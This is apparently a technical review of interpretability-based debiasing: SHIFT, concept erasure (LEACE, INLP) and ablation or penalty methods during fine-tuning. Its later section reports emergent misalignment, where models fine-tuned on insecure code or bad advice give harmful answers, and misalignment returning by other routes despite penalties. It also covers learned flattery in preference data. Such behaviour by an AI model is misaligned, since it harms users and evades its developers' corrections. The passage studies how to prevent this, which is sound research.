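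The first step selected 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant. Most of the Pythia latents detected gendered pronouns or names, and only a few carried information about the profession.

The table gives results, in per cent, on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The "Gender" column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% in this column.

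| Method | Pythia: worst group | Pythia: average | Pythia: gender | Gemma: worst group | Gemma: average | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 18.2 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random ablation | 24.4 | 61.8 | 87.5 | 18.0 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 83.3 | 60.1 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 88.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
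| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 93.1 | 52.0 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 88.5 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The original classifiers mostly predicted gender. Their average accuracy on the two groups where gender points to the wrong profession equals the "average" column minus the amount by which the "gender" column exceeds 50. For Pythia, this is 61.9 − 37.4 = 24.5%, compared with 99.3% on the other two groups.

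SHIFT with retraining nearly closed this gap. On Gemma it reached 92.9% on the worst group, against 93.1% for the oracle, and on Pythia it fell three points short. The table has no error bars, so the 0.2-point difference on Gemma could be noise.

The size of the gain on Gemma depends partly on which layer Marks and colleagues chose. Many layers gave equally accurate classifiers on the biased data. The researchers chose layer 22 because the unrepaired classifier did worst there on the balanced set, which left the most room for improvement. This was the only choice for which they used balanced labels, and they disclose it. Someone who picked a layer without such labels would probably have started with a less biased classifier and gained less from the repair.

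### Why retraining on biased data helps

Without retraining, SHIFT got only 50.0% on Gemma's worst group, even though the classifier hardly used gender any more. A toy classifier shows how this can happen. Let F be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let N be 1 if the text mentions nursing and 0 otherwise, and let the classifier answer "nurse" when

3F + N − 2 > 0

This classifier is right on every male professor and female nurse. If we ablate F, the score is at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls everyone a professor. It no longer depends on gender, but its threshold was set when the score included F. Retraining the head on the same biased data can fix this. With F always zero, only N separates the two labels, so the head learns a threshold between N = 0 and N = 1 and gets all four groups right.

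The Gemma results fit this explanation. The "average" and "gender" columns imply that SHIFT without retraining averaged 74.5% on the two groups where gender is misleading. The worse of the two scored 50.0%, so the other must have scored about 99%. The repaired classifier apparently favoured one profession regardless of gender.

Retraining hardly brought the bias back, even though SAE latents don't capture everything and the head could have found traces of gender elsewhere in the activations. The gender score fell from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia and rose from 51.5% to 52.4% on Gemma.

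### Did it matter which features went?

Ablating the same number of randomly chosen latents had almost no effect. This shows that not just any damage to the model would reduce the bias, but the control is weak because most latents in a large SAE have little to do with this classifier.

A stricter control would ablate every latent that the first step selects and then retrain. On Gemma, the researchers ablated all but three of the 46, so this control might have worked nearly as well without anyone inspecting the latents. The table doesn't include it, so it is unclear how much human judgement contributed on that model.

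The two "skylines" replace human judgement with information that SHIFT isn't allowed to use. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 or 43 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated them. Average accuracy was the same as SHIFT's on Pythia and 4.8 points higher on Gemma, both without retraining. They conclude that the person chose the best latents, or nearly the best.

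SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead over the feature skyline on Pythia's worst group is doubtful, because the skyline's 62.9% is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. With four groups of equal size, an average of 88.5% and a gender score of 54.3% imply that every group must score at least about 68%. The 62.9% may come from a different run or test sample.

The neuron skyline does the same with individual neurons, but sets each to its average value instead of zero. It reached only 41.5% accuracy on Pythia's worst group, and it made the classifier worse on Gemma. The neurons that contributed most to predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, so removing them impaired both predictions.

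Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons represented. Human raters, scoring interpretability from 0 to 100, gave an average of 36.0 to the neurons most important for this task and 81.5 to the most important Pythia latents. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find both harder to interpret. Still, these comparisons are good evidence that SAE latents work better than neurons for this kind of repair.

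### Concept bottleneck probing

The strongest baseline needs no SAE. Concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from a method for medical images, forces the classifier to work from a short list of relevant concepts:

1. Choose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "patient", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation".
2. Run each keyword through the language model, take the resulting activation vector, and subtract the average of the 20 vectors.
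3. Describe each biography by 20 numbers, its cosine similarity to each keyword vector. This measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Train a linear classifier on these 20 numbers, using the biased data.

Both methods use a person's knowledge of the task, but at different points. In SHIFT, the person looks at what the classifier uses and removes what is irrelevant. In concept bottleneck probing, the person lists what is relevant in advance, and the method discards everything else. This takes a few minutes, and nobody has to identify the cue. Concept bottleneck probing fails if the list leaves out something important or if the keyword vectors carry the cue. For example, the vector for "nurse" may point partly in a female direction, which could explain why the gender score on Pythia was still 60.1%.

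On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, against 50.0% for SHIFT without retraining. SHIFT with retraining is the fairer comparison, because concept bottleneck probing trains its classifier after the bottleneck is in place. With retraining, SHIFT scored 6.2 points higher than concept bottleneck probing on Gemma and 21.3 points higher on Pythia.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this lead may disappear in larger models. The study repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion parameters. The table shows the study's worst-group accuracies. Its Pythia results add no independent evidence because they are almost identical to the original ones.

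| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Oracle | 91.7 | 90.5 |

On the larger model, twenty keywords did slightly better on the worst group than SHIFT with retraining, although SHIFT averaged higher (96.0% against 94.7%). Both came within about a point of the oracle, so the task may be too easy at this model size to show a difference between the two methods. SHIFT without retraining again scored far lower on both models.

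Yin and colleagues also found a much faster way to do the first step. Their method, CircuitLasso, trains a sparse linear classifier directly on the latents of one layer and ranks them by the size of their weights. A person then reads the top latents, as in SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took about two minutes of computing, including retraining, compared with nearly 18 for SHIFT. Neither time includes the person's reading. Worst-group accuracy was 91.5%, so integrated gradients is not essential to the result.

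### Why reweighting cannot help here

Group DRO, JTT and DFR are missing from these tables, and for good reason. Write yᵢ for the profession label of training example i and sᵢ for the person's gender, each coded as 0 or 1. In the biased data yᵢ = sᵢ for every example. For any classifier h and any weights wᵢ, it follows that

Σ wᵢ × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) = Σ wᵢ × loss(h(xᵢ), sᵢ)

The left side is the weighted loss for predicting profession, and the right side is the weighted loss for predicting gender. They are equal for any weights, so no choice of weights can make the training objective favour profession.

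Each method runs into this in its own way:

- Group DRO has no loss to reduce for male nurses and female professors, because neither group has any examples.
- Every mistake that JTT could upweight is still a male professor or a female nurse.
- DFR's balanced dataset would be empty. Retraining the last layer on the two remaining groups instead is just ordinary training.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested two of the three methods in this situation by removing both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for ERM, 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for group DRO, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of the two remaining groups contains a single type of bird, so group DRO can only balance the labels. Its higher accuracy than ERM therefore doesn't show that it learned to recognize the birds. Its average accuracy was 55.6%, only slightly better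 than guessing.

Reweighting helped somewhat on their version of MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8% with ERM to about 40% with either method. Weights can still influence which of several equally good solutions training reaches. For example, if some biographies hardly reveal the person's gender, giving them more weight could push a classifier to rely on profession instead. But this depends on the data happening to include such examples, and 40% is still poor when guessing gives 33%.

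It was therefore reasonable for Marks and colleagues to leave these methods out. SHIFT's result also does not show that it is better than them, because they solve a different problem with different information. A single male nurse in the training data would change the equation above, and this result does not show how SHIFT compares with reweighting when there are a few such examples.

Other repairs to the data remain possible, because editing existing examples can fill an empty group. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of attorneys and paralegals from the same collection, which has too few examples of some combinations of gender and profession to build training sets with a chosen correlation. The paper creates the missing biographies by changing the gender references in existing ones. This requires knowing little more than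 that gender is the cue.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses unlabelled data instead. It trains two classifiers on top of a shared network. Both are trained to fit the biased training labels while making predictions on unlabelled pictures from the target setting that are as statistically independent as possible. One classifier can then learn to use the bird and the other the background. The researchers choose between them using labels for 16 pictures on which the two disagree. When the Waterbirds training data had no minority groups, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group.

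A person's judgment can sometimes replace even those few labels. In one test, Lee and colleagues joined a digit to a car or truck in each picture, then made heat maps of the region each classifier used. The heat maps for one training picture were enough to show which classifier used the vehicle. This is similar to the human step in SHIFT, except that the person judges whole classifiers instead of individual latents.

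### The information SHIFT uses instead

SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, but it uses three other sources of information. The first is a set of pretrained SAEs. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained their own on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from The Pile, a large general text collection. For Gemma, they used public ones. Training SAEs takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once per model.

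The second is unlabelled text, used both to train the SAEs and to interpret the latents. The Pile presumably mentions many male nurses. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024), a post by Marks explaining the reasoning behind SHIFT, distinguishes a hard version of the problem, with no inputs at all from the missing groups, from a relaxed version that allows unlabelled inputs. DivDis addresses the relaxed version, and Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard one. A commenter objected that SHIFT is closer to the relaxed version, because people interpret the latents using text in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated.

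Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a person reading them would still notice that a latent responds only to female pronouns. That person couldn't strictly rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange thing for a latent to represent. He accepted that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour. Nobody in the exchange tested the claim, though it would be easy to test by hiding the Pile examples from the person who reads the latents.

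The third source is the person's judgement. Marks and colleagues built the dataset themselves and knew that the cue was gender, although the SHIFT procedure, as they say, doesn't require knowing the cue in advance. The experiment therefore shows that people who already know the cue can sort the latents correctly, but not that someone would discover an unknown cue this way. Marks and colleagues also note that different people may label the same latent differently.

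Sorting the latents was easy in this case because gender shows up in individual words, and many latents responded to just those words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later found that deleting those words from the biographies works about as well. Marks calls the interpretation task trivial and expects SHIFT to fail on harder ones. His example is a classifier that should recognise true statements but has learned to recognise statements that smart people believe. A person would then have to tell a latent for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", and the texts that activate them might look the same.

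## Can simpler methods with the same information do as well?

Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the spurious cue when they sorted the SAE latents of their profession classifier. Anyone who knows the cue can also try a much simpler method, such as deleting "he" and "she" from the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a spring 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports this test on Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two original models. It also examines which of the ablated latents accounted for most of the effect.

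### Ablating only the embedding latents

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that is the same in every context. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words. Ten of SHIFT's 55 latents came from the SAE on the embeddings. These latents can respond only to the token itself, so ablating them is close to deleting particular words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, without retraining its head.

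| Latents ablated | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 later latents | 84 | 58.5 |

The ten embedding latents alone came within four points of full SHIFT on the worst group, while leaving them out lowered the worst-group score by 17.5 points. The later latents may be more useful than that drop suggests, because the post doesn't test whether retraining the head would raise their score, as it did for full SHIFT.

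Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already found a similar pattern. Average accuracy rose from 59% to 86% when they ablated latents in the embeddings only, to 84% with latents in the later layers only, and to 88% with both. But they reached 90% with a single SAE on layer 4, using a newer type called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The repair therefore doesn't require access to the embeddings, but it may still amount to removing words, because information about which pronouns occurred can persist into layer 4.

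### Deleting the gendered words

To test deletion, the post's author removed pronouns and gendered honorifics (such as "Mr") from the biographies, then trained a linear probe on layer 1 activations from the biased data. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% on the worst group. SHIFT with retraining scored 93.1% and 89.0%, so deletion did equally well without an SAE.

However, SHIFT's classifier uses layer 4, and deletion with a probe on that layer averaged 86.5% accuracy, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. The post gives no worst-group figure for this layer 4 result and doesn't explain the choice of layer 1. Someone with only the biased data would have had little reason to prefer layer 1, since probes on both layers would probably fit the training labels almost perfectly.

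One possible reason for the drop at layer 4 is that the deletion was incomplete. The post's example biography of a nurse would still contain the name Alison and the phrase "mother of two". Deeper layers may combine such hints into a clearer gender signal. Deleting first names and family words as well would be an easy way to check this.

The author also trained probes directly on a different model's embeddings, averaged over each biography. This average depends only on which tokens occur and how often. With the gendered words deleted, a probe trained on the biased data reached 92.7%, so telling nurses from professors hardly requires a language model. The oracle reached only 89% in this test, though the author notes that this ranking came from one random seed. Differences of a few points between methods on this task may therefore mean little.

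Deleting words works only if someone knows the cue and can list the words that carry it. If the cue were a writing style, for example, there would be no short list to delete.

### Marks's reply

In the comments, Marks agreed that deletion matches SHIFT on this task when both have the same information, and he accepted that the post refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simple baselines. He distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT worked as intended, because retraining the head didn't bring the bias back.

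Marks notes that SHIFT may have worked only because ablating these latents was equivalent to deleting words, in which case it could fail in the same cases as deletion. He therefore finds it shaky to argue that deletion will fail on harder cues but that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail there. He considers the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. He suggests comparing the two methods on a task from Karvonen and colleagues that uses Amazon reviews, where product category is correlated with whether the review is positive. Deletion should be much harder there because people express approval in so many ways.

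Marks also says that SHIFT can still reveal a cue nobody has noticed. In another comment, however, he writes that he is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations, and he cites a result in which ordinary linear probes also identified some. He is more impressed that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate it. Because of the deletion result, he considers SHIFT less likely to succeed on harder tasks, but he thinks the conceptual argument for it still holds.

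### How linear concept erasure works

Linear concept erasure removes the cue from the activations instead of the text. It needs no SAE or interpretation of latents, but it does need a cue label for each example, such as the gender of the person in each biography. It aims for "linear guardedness", meaning that a linear classifier trained to predict the cue from the edited activations does no better than one that ignores them.

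Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier with weights *w* to predict the cue from the activation vector *a*.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along *w*: *a′ = a − (w·a ÷ w·w) w*
3. Repeat with the edited activations until no new classifier beats guessing.

After the second step, *w·a′* is zero for every input, so the classifier can no longer detect the cue. Another classifier may still find it in a different direction, so the procedure repeats. Each round removes one dimension if the cue has two values.

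LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that activations are linearly guarded exactly when their average is the same for every value of the cue. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss over a group is at least as high as its loss at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average, the classifier can do no better than a constant prediction.

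It is therefore enough to remove the difference between the averages. Let *δ* be the average activation for women minus the average for men, *μ* the overall average, and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions of the activations vary together. If the cue has two values and *Σ* has an inverse, the LEACE formula simplifies to

*a′ = a − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) ÷ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ*

The number in square brackets determines how much of *δ* to subtract from each activation. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant, this one achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change.

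Leaving out *Σ⁻¹* gives difference-of-means erasure, or mean projection. It removes the same direction and guarantees linear guardedness too, but usually changes the activations more. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of erasing a concept with a "steering" direction is a special case of LEACE when the data has zero mean and its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### A two-dimensional example

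Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *F* and *N*. *F* is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and *N* is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The data contain ten biographies, and gender predicts profession in eight of them. The average activation is (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men, so *δ* = (2, 1.2) and *μ* = (0, 0). The number in square brackets is *F*/2, so LEACE turns (*F*, *N*) into (0, *N* − 0.6*F*).

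| Biography | Count | Original | LEACE | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.18, 0.29) |
| Female professor | 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (0.71, −1.18) |
| Male nurse | 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (−0.71, 1.18) |
| Male professor | 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0.18, −0.29) |

After LEACE, the second number averages zero for both women and men, as intended. It is still positive for every nurse and negative for every professor, so a classifier can get all four groups right.

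But the second number still carries information about gender. Among nurses, it is 0.4 for women and 1.6 for men, which is enough to tell them apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a concept across the whole dataset from erasing it within each class of the task. Even without separating the classes, guessing "woman" whenever the second number is positive is right for eight of the ten biographies. Logistic regression wouldn't learn this rule, because the guarantee covers the loss it minimises, not the accuracy of every possible threshold.

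INLP can do more damage on the same data. Its first classifier could rely on *F* alone, and removing *F* leaves (0, *N*). Profession still predicts gender for eight of the ten people, so the second round removes *N* too, leaving nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this problem by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Profession can't help predict gender within that group, so in the example INLP removes only *F*. This version needs both men and women in the chosen profession.

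The last two columns of the table contain the same information, because each pair in the last column is a multiple of the LEACE value beside it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. So if a repair ends by retraining the head, difference of means should do as well as LEACE, unless the training penalises large weights.

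### Results on Bias in Bios

The published tests of INLP and LEACE use all 28 professions in Bias in Bios, with the dataset's natural correlations between gender and profession. They measure bias by comparing how often the classifier correctly identifies a profession for men and for women. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.20. Each cell in the table shows the root mean square of these gaps across all professions, before and after erasure. Large gaps count more in this average.

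| Method and input | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| INLP, sums of word vectors | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT activations | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT activations | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT activations, classifier refitted | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 |

On BERT, a language model from 2018, both methods roughly halved the gap, and LEACE lost less accuracy. Much of the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations. As in the example, equal averages for men and women overall don't guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

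INLP's procedure also includes refitting the classifier, so the last row is probably the fairer comparison. In that comparison, INLP has the smaller gap (0.095 against 0.158) and LEACE has the higher accuracy. This may be because INLP was applied to gender within professions, which is a stricter criterion.

Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to erase gender from BERT and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued cue, which is enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting the cue across the whole dataset. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues likewise found that one difference-of-means projection removed the target information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining information less.

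None of these methods is claimed to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the removed information. After INLP was applied to word vectors, a linear classifier predicted a word's gender association with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. This limitation matters less for a repair like SHIFT's, where the edited activations go into a linear head, than for a repair in the middle of a network.

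*Null It Out* also compares INLP with word deletion. In an earlier study, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed all pronouns and names from the biographies and trained a classifier on word vectors. The gender gap in each profession still correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in it. INLP, with those words left in, lowered this correlation from 0.896 to 0.425. The 0.71 and 0.425 figures come from different studies, and they measure how closely the gap follows the share of women, not how large the gap is. Still, they suggest that deletion leaves a good deal of gender information in the text when the task covers more professions than nurse and professor.

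### Erasure when the cue predicts the label perfectly

Erasure reduces accuracy more when the cue and the label are more strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicts the sentiment of tweets, where the cue was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of one class and 20% of the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between dialects fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, because dialect helps to predict sentiment if the test tweets have the same imbalance.

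In SHIFT's training data, the gender labels are identical to the profession labels, so the difference *δ* between women and men is also the difference between nurses and professors. Fitting LEACE on these data gives nurses and professors the same average representation, so a retrained linear head can learn nothing about profession.

The refinements don't avoid this problem:

- INLP within a single profession has no gender difference to learn, because everyone in the profession has the same gender.
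- *No Training Wheels* (2025) takes the difference of means between groups with the same label but different cue values, which would require male nurses or female professors.
- Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, erases the cue while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label. When the cue and the label are identical, it would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

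Erasure therefore can't replace SHIFT using only SHIFT's labelled data. It needs other examples in which the cue varies separately from the label. Such examples are easy to find for gender. Someone could label the gender of architects and journalists from the pronouns in their biographies, fit LEACE on those biographies and apply it to the nurses and professors. This would work if the model represents gender similarly across professions. Marks's harder example is distinguishing what is true from what smart people believe. Suitable labels for that might be as hard to get as the missing training examples.

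A list of word pairs requires even less data, since the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" gives a rough gender direction. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the directions given by ten such pairs from word vectors. A linear classifier could still predict a word's gender association with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare SAE ablation with LEACE or difference of means on the same spurious-cue task. Karvonen and colleagues cite INLP and LEACE, but use erasure tasks to evaluate SAEs and say they don't aim to improve on existing erasure methods. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) comes closest. It compares LEACE with a method that rewrites an image's activations as a sparse sum of concept directions, but those directions come from a list of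 named concepts, whereas an SAE learns its own. The paper also uses erasure to explain a model's behaviour rather than to repair it.

The missing experiment, which would take few resources, is to fit LEACE on biographies from other professions, retrain the head on the biased biographies of nurses and professors, and compare the worst-group accuracy with SHIFT's.

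## Does removing features help when a language model is fine-tuned?

In the experiments on biographies, researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. Fine-tuning trains the language model itself further, so if someone removes a direction that carries an unwanted property, the model may learn to represent that property in another way. In fine-tuning, the unwanted property is also often a habit in the model's answers, such as flattery, rather than reliance on a cue in the input.

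### Ablating directions during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It starts with directions in the model's activations that someone has labelled as carrying an unwanted concept. These can come from SAE latents or principal components (the directions along which a set of activations varies most). Throughout fine-tuning, CAFT projects these directions out of the activations, as INLP does with a probe's direction. Later layers can't use them to reduce the training loss, so the model has to learn the task without them. SHIFT instead ablates latents after the classifier has come to rely on them, then retrains the head to compensate.

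One test of CAFT concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a spurious correlation. The prompt used to generate the training examples asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so the coding task and a malicious persona appear together in every example, as the task and the spurious cue do in SHIFT's biographies.

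The table gives their results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The task is to write insecure code, so a higher score in the last column is better.

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 39.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| GRASP | 0.0 | 92.3 |

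Removing principal components cut misaligned answers by almost nine-tenths. Removing SAE latents cut them by only two-fifths, but preserved slightly more of the task performance. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original study rather than new runs, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between them and the other rows. The misalignment rate also depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are counted. The table excludes them, and including them makes the rate for ordinary fine-tuning 59.1%.

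GRASP, from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, needs neither an SAE nor a labelled direction. It fine-tunes the model once as usual and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix. It then starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every gradient. The pattern should capture the persona, because the persona is the same in every example while a complex task spreads its effect over many patterns. If the task is simple, the pattern could capture the task instead. Unlike CAFT, GRASP lets the model keep using whatever it had already learned about the concept.

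Betley and colleagues found that the misalignment did not appear when the training data presented the same insecure code as educational material. The GRASP study discusses this result but doesn't include this kind of fix to the training data in its comparison.

### Ablation during training and after it

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also compared ablation during and after fine-tuning, using directions derived from GRASP's first step. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly wrong medical advice and, separately, on financial advice from Reddit that leaned politically right. The medical task score measures how closely answers to medical questions follow the style of the training data. The political score is the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics unrelated to finance.

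| Method | Medical: misaligned (%) | Medical: task score (0–5) | Reddit: right-leaning | Reddit: financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The evidence is mixed on whether ablation works better during or after training. On the medical data, ablation after training removed more misalignment than ablation during training, but it halved the task score, and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions. This fits the idea that a model trained with a direction comes to depend on it. On the Reddit data, ablation after training also reduced the political drift more, and the content score was only slightly lower.

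The researchers could easily have rebalanced the Reddit data, because they had political labels for 16,358 documents and created the skew themselves by combining all 2,385 right-leaning documents with 1,022 neutral ones. They didn't test a more balanced selection. The model without fine-tuning also gave the best financial answers by their score, so skipping fine-tuning was the simplest fix in this experiment.

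### Penalising SAE latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise SAE latents instead of ablating them. They choose the latents by experiment, without relying on a person to interpret them:

1. Fine-tune a model until it becomes misaligned, and find the latents whose activations changed most on 44 test prompts.
2. Keep a latent if adding its direction makes the original model misaligned and subtracting it makes the misaligned model behave better.
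3. Rank the remaining latents by the size of this effect, allowing only a limited number of incoherent answers.

They then fine-tune the original model again with an extra loss. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, *f* − *f*₀)²

where *f* is its activation in the model being trained, *f*₀ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength. If *f*₀ is 2, an activation of 5 costs 9λ and an activation of 1 costs nothing. The model can still use the latent as much as it did before.

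After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, a Llama model with eight billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 40% of general prompts. Penalising 20 latents during fine-tuning lowered the rate to 21% at a penalty strength of λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher strength. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with little extra incoherence. Across six kinds of training data, penalising the same latents at an intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93%.

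The choice of latents mattered. Penalising random latents, or those whose activations had changed most, gave only a partial reduction or none. This is a stronger control than SHIFT's random ablation because it includes latents that fine-tuning did affect.

However, misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. A new search found other latents in the same layer that could control the behaviour, so it had apparently returned by another route. GRASP's comparison shows a similar pattern for a labelled direction on the insecure-code task, where misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. SHIFT's retraining could not create another route inside the model, because it changed only the linear head.

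BLOCK-EM had a better trade-off between misalignment and task performance than four other methods, including one that edits the training prompts. None of the four adds good answers on other topics to the training data, which would be an obvious fix. BLOCK-EM also uses more information than SHIFT, because it needs prompts that reveal the unwanted behaviour and a judge that can recognise it.

### Changing the training prompts

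The data-side method in that comparison is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on a spurious cue by training a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each training prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, in this case to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance. Because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general rule. The instruction is left out at test time. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

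Reweighting couldn't have done this, because the correlation is perfect and leaves no counterexamples to upweight. A data-side method can therefore work without counterexamples if someone knows the cue and the model follows instructions. Prompts that named a different concept did much worse. The wording can matter too. In a task where the model learned to agree with users' solutions to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

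The study doesn't test feature-level repair. Its restaurant task would be a good place to do so.

### Style and flattery in preference data

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers also contain more bold text or flattery, the model may learn those too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to prevent this, using Dolci, a public preference dataset.

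They tried to stop a Llama model from learning one formatting habit at a time: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables. Each method needed some way to detect or represent the habit, such as SAE latents, a linear probe or a difference of means. The researchers could use a detector to remove the relevant tokens from training, or to change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (detector's score)

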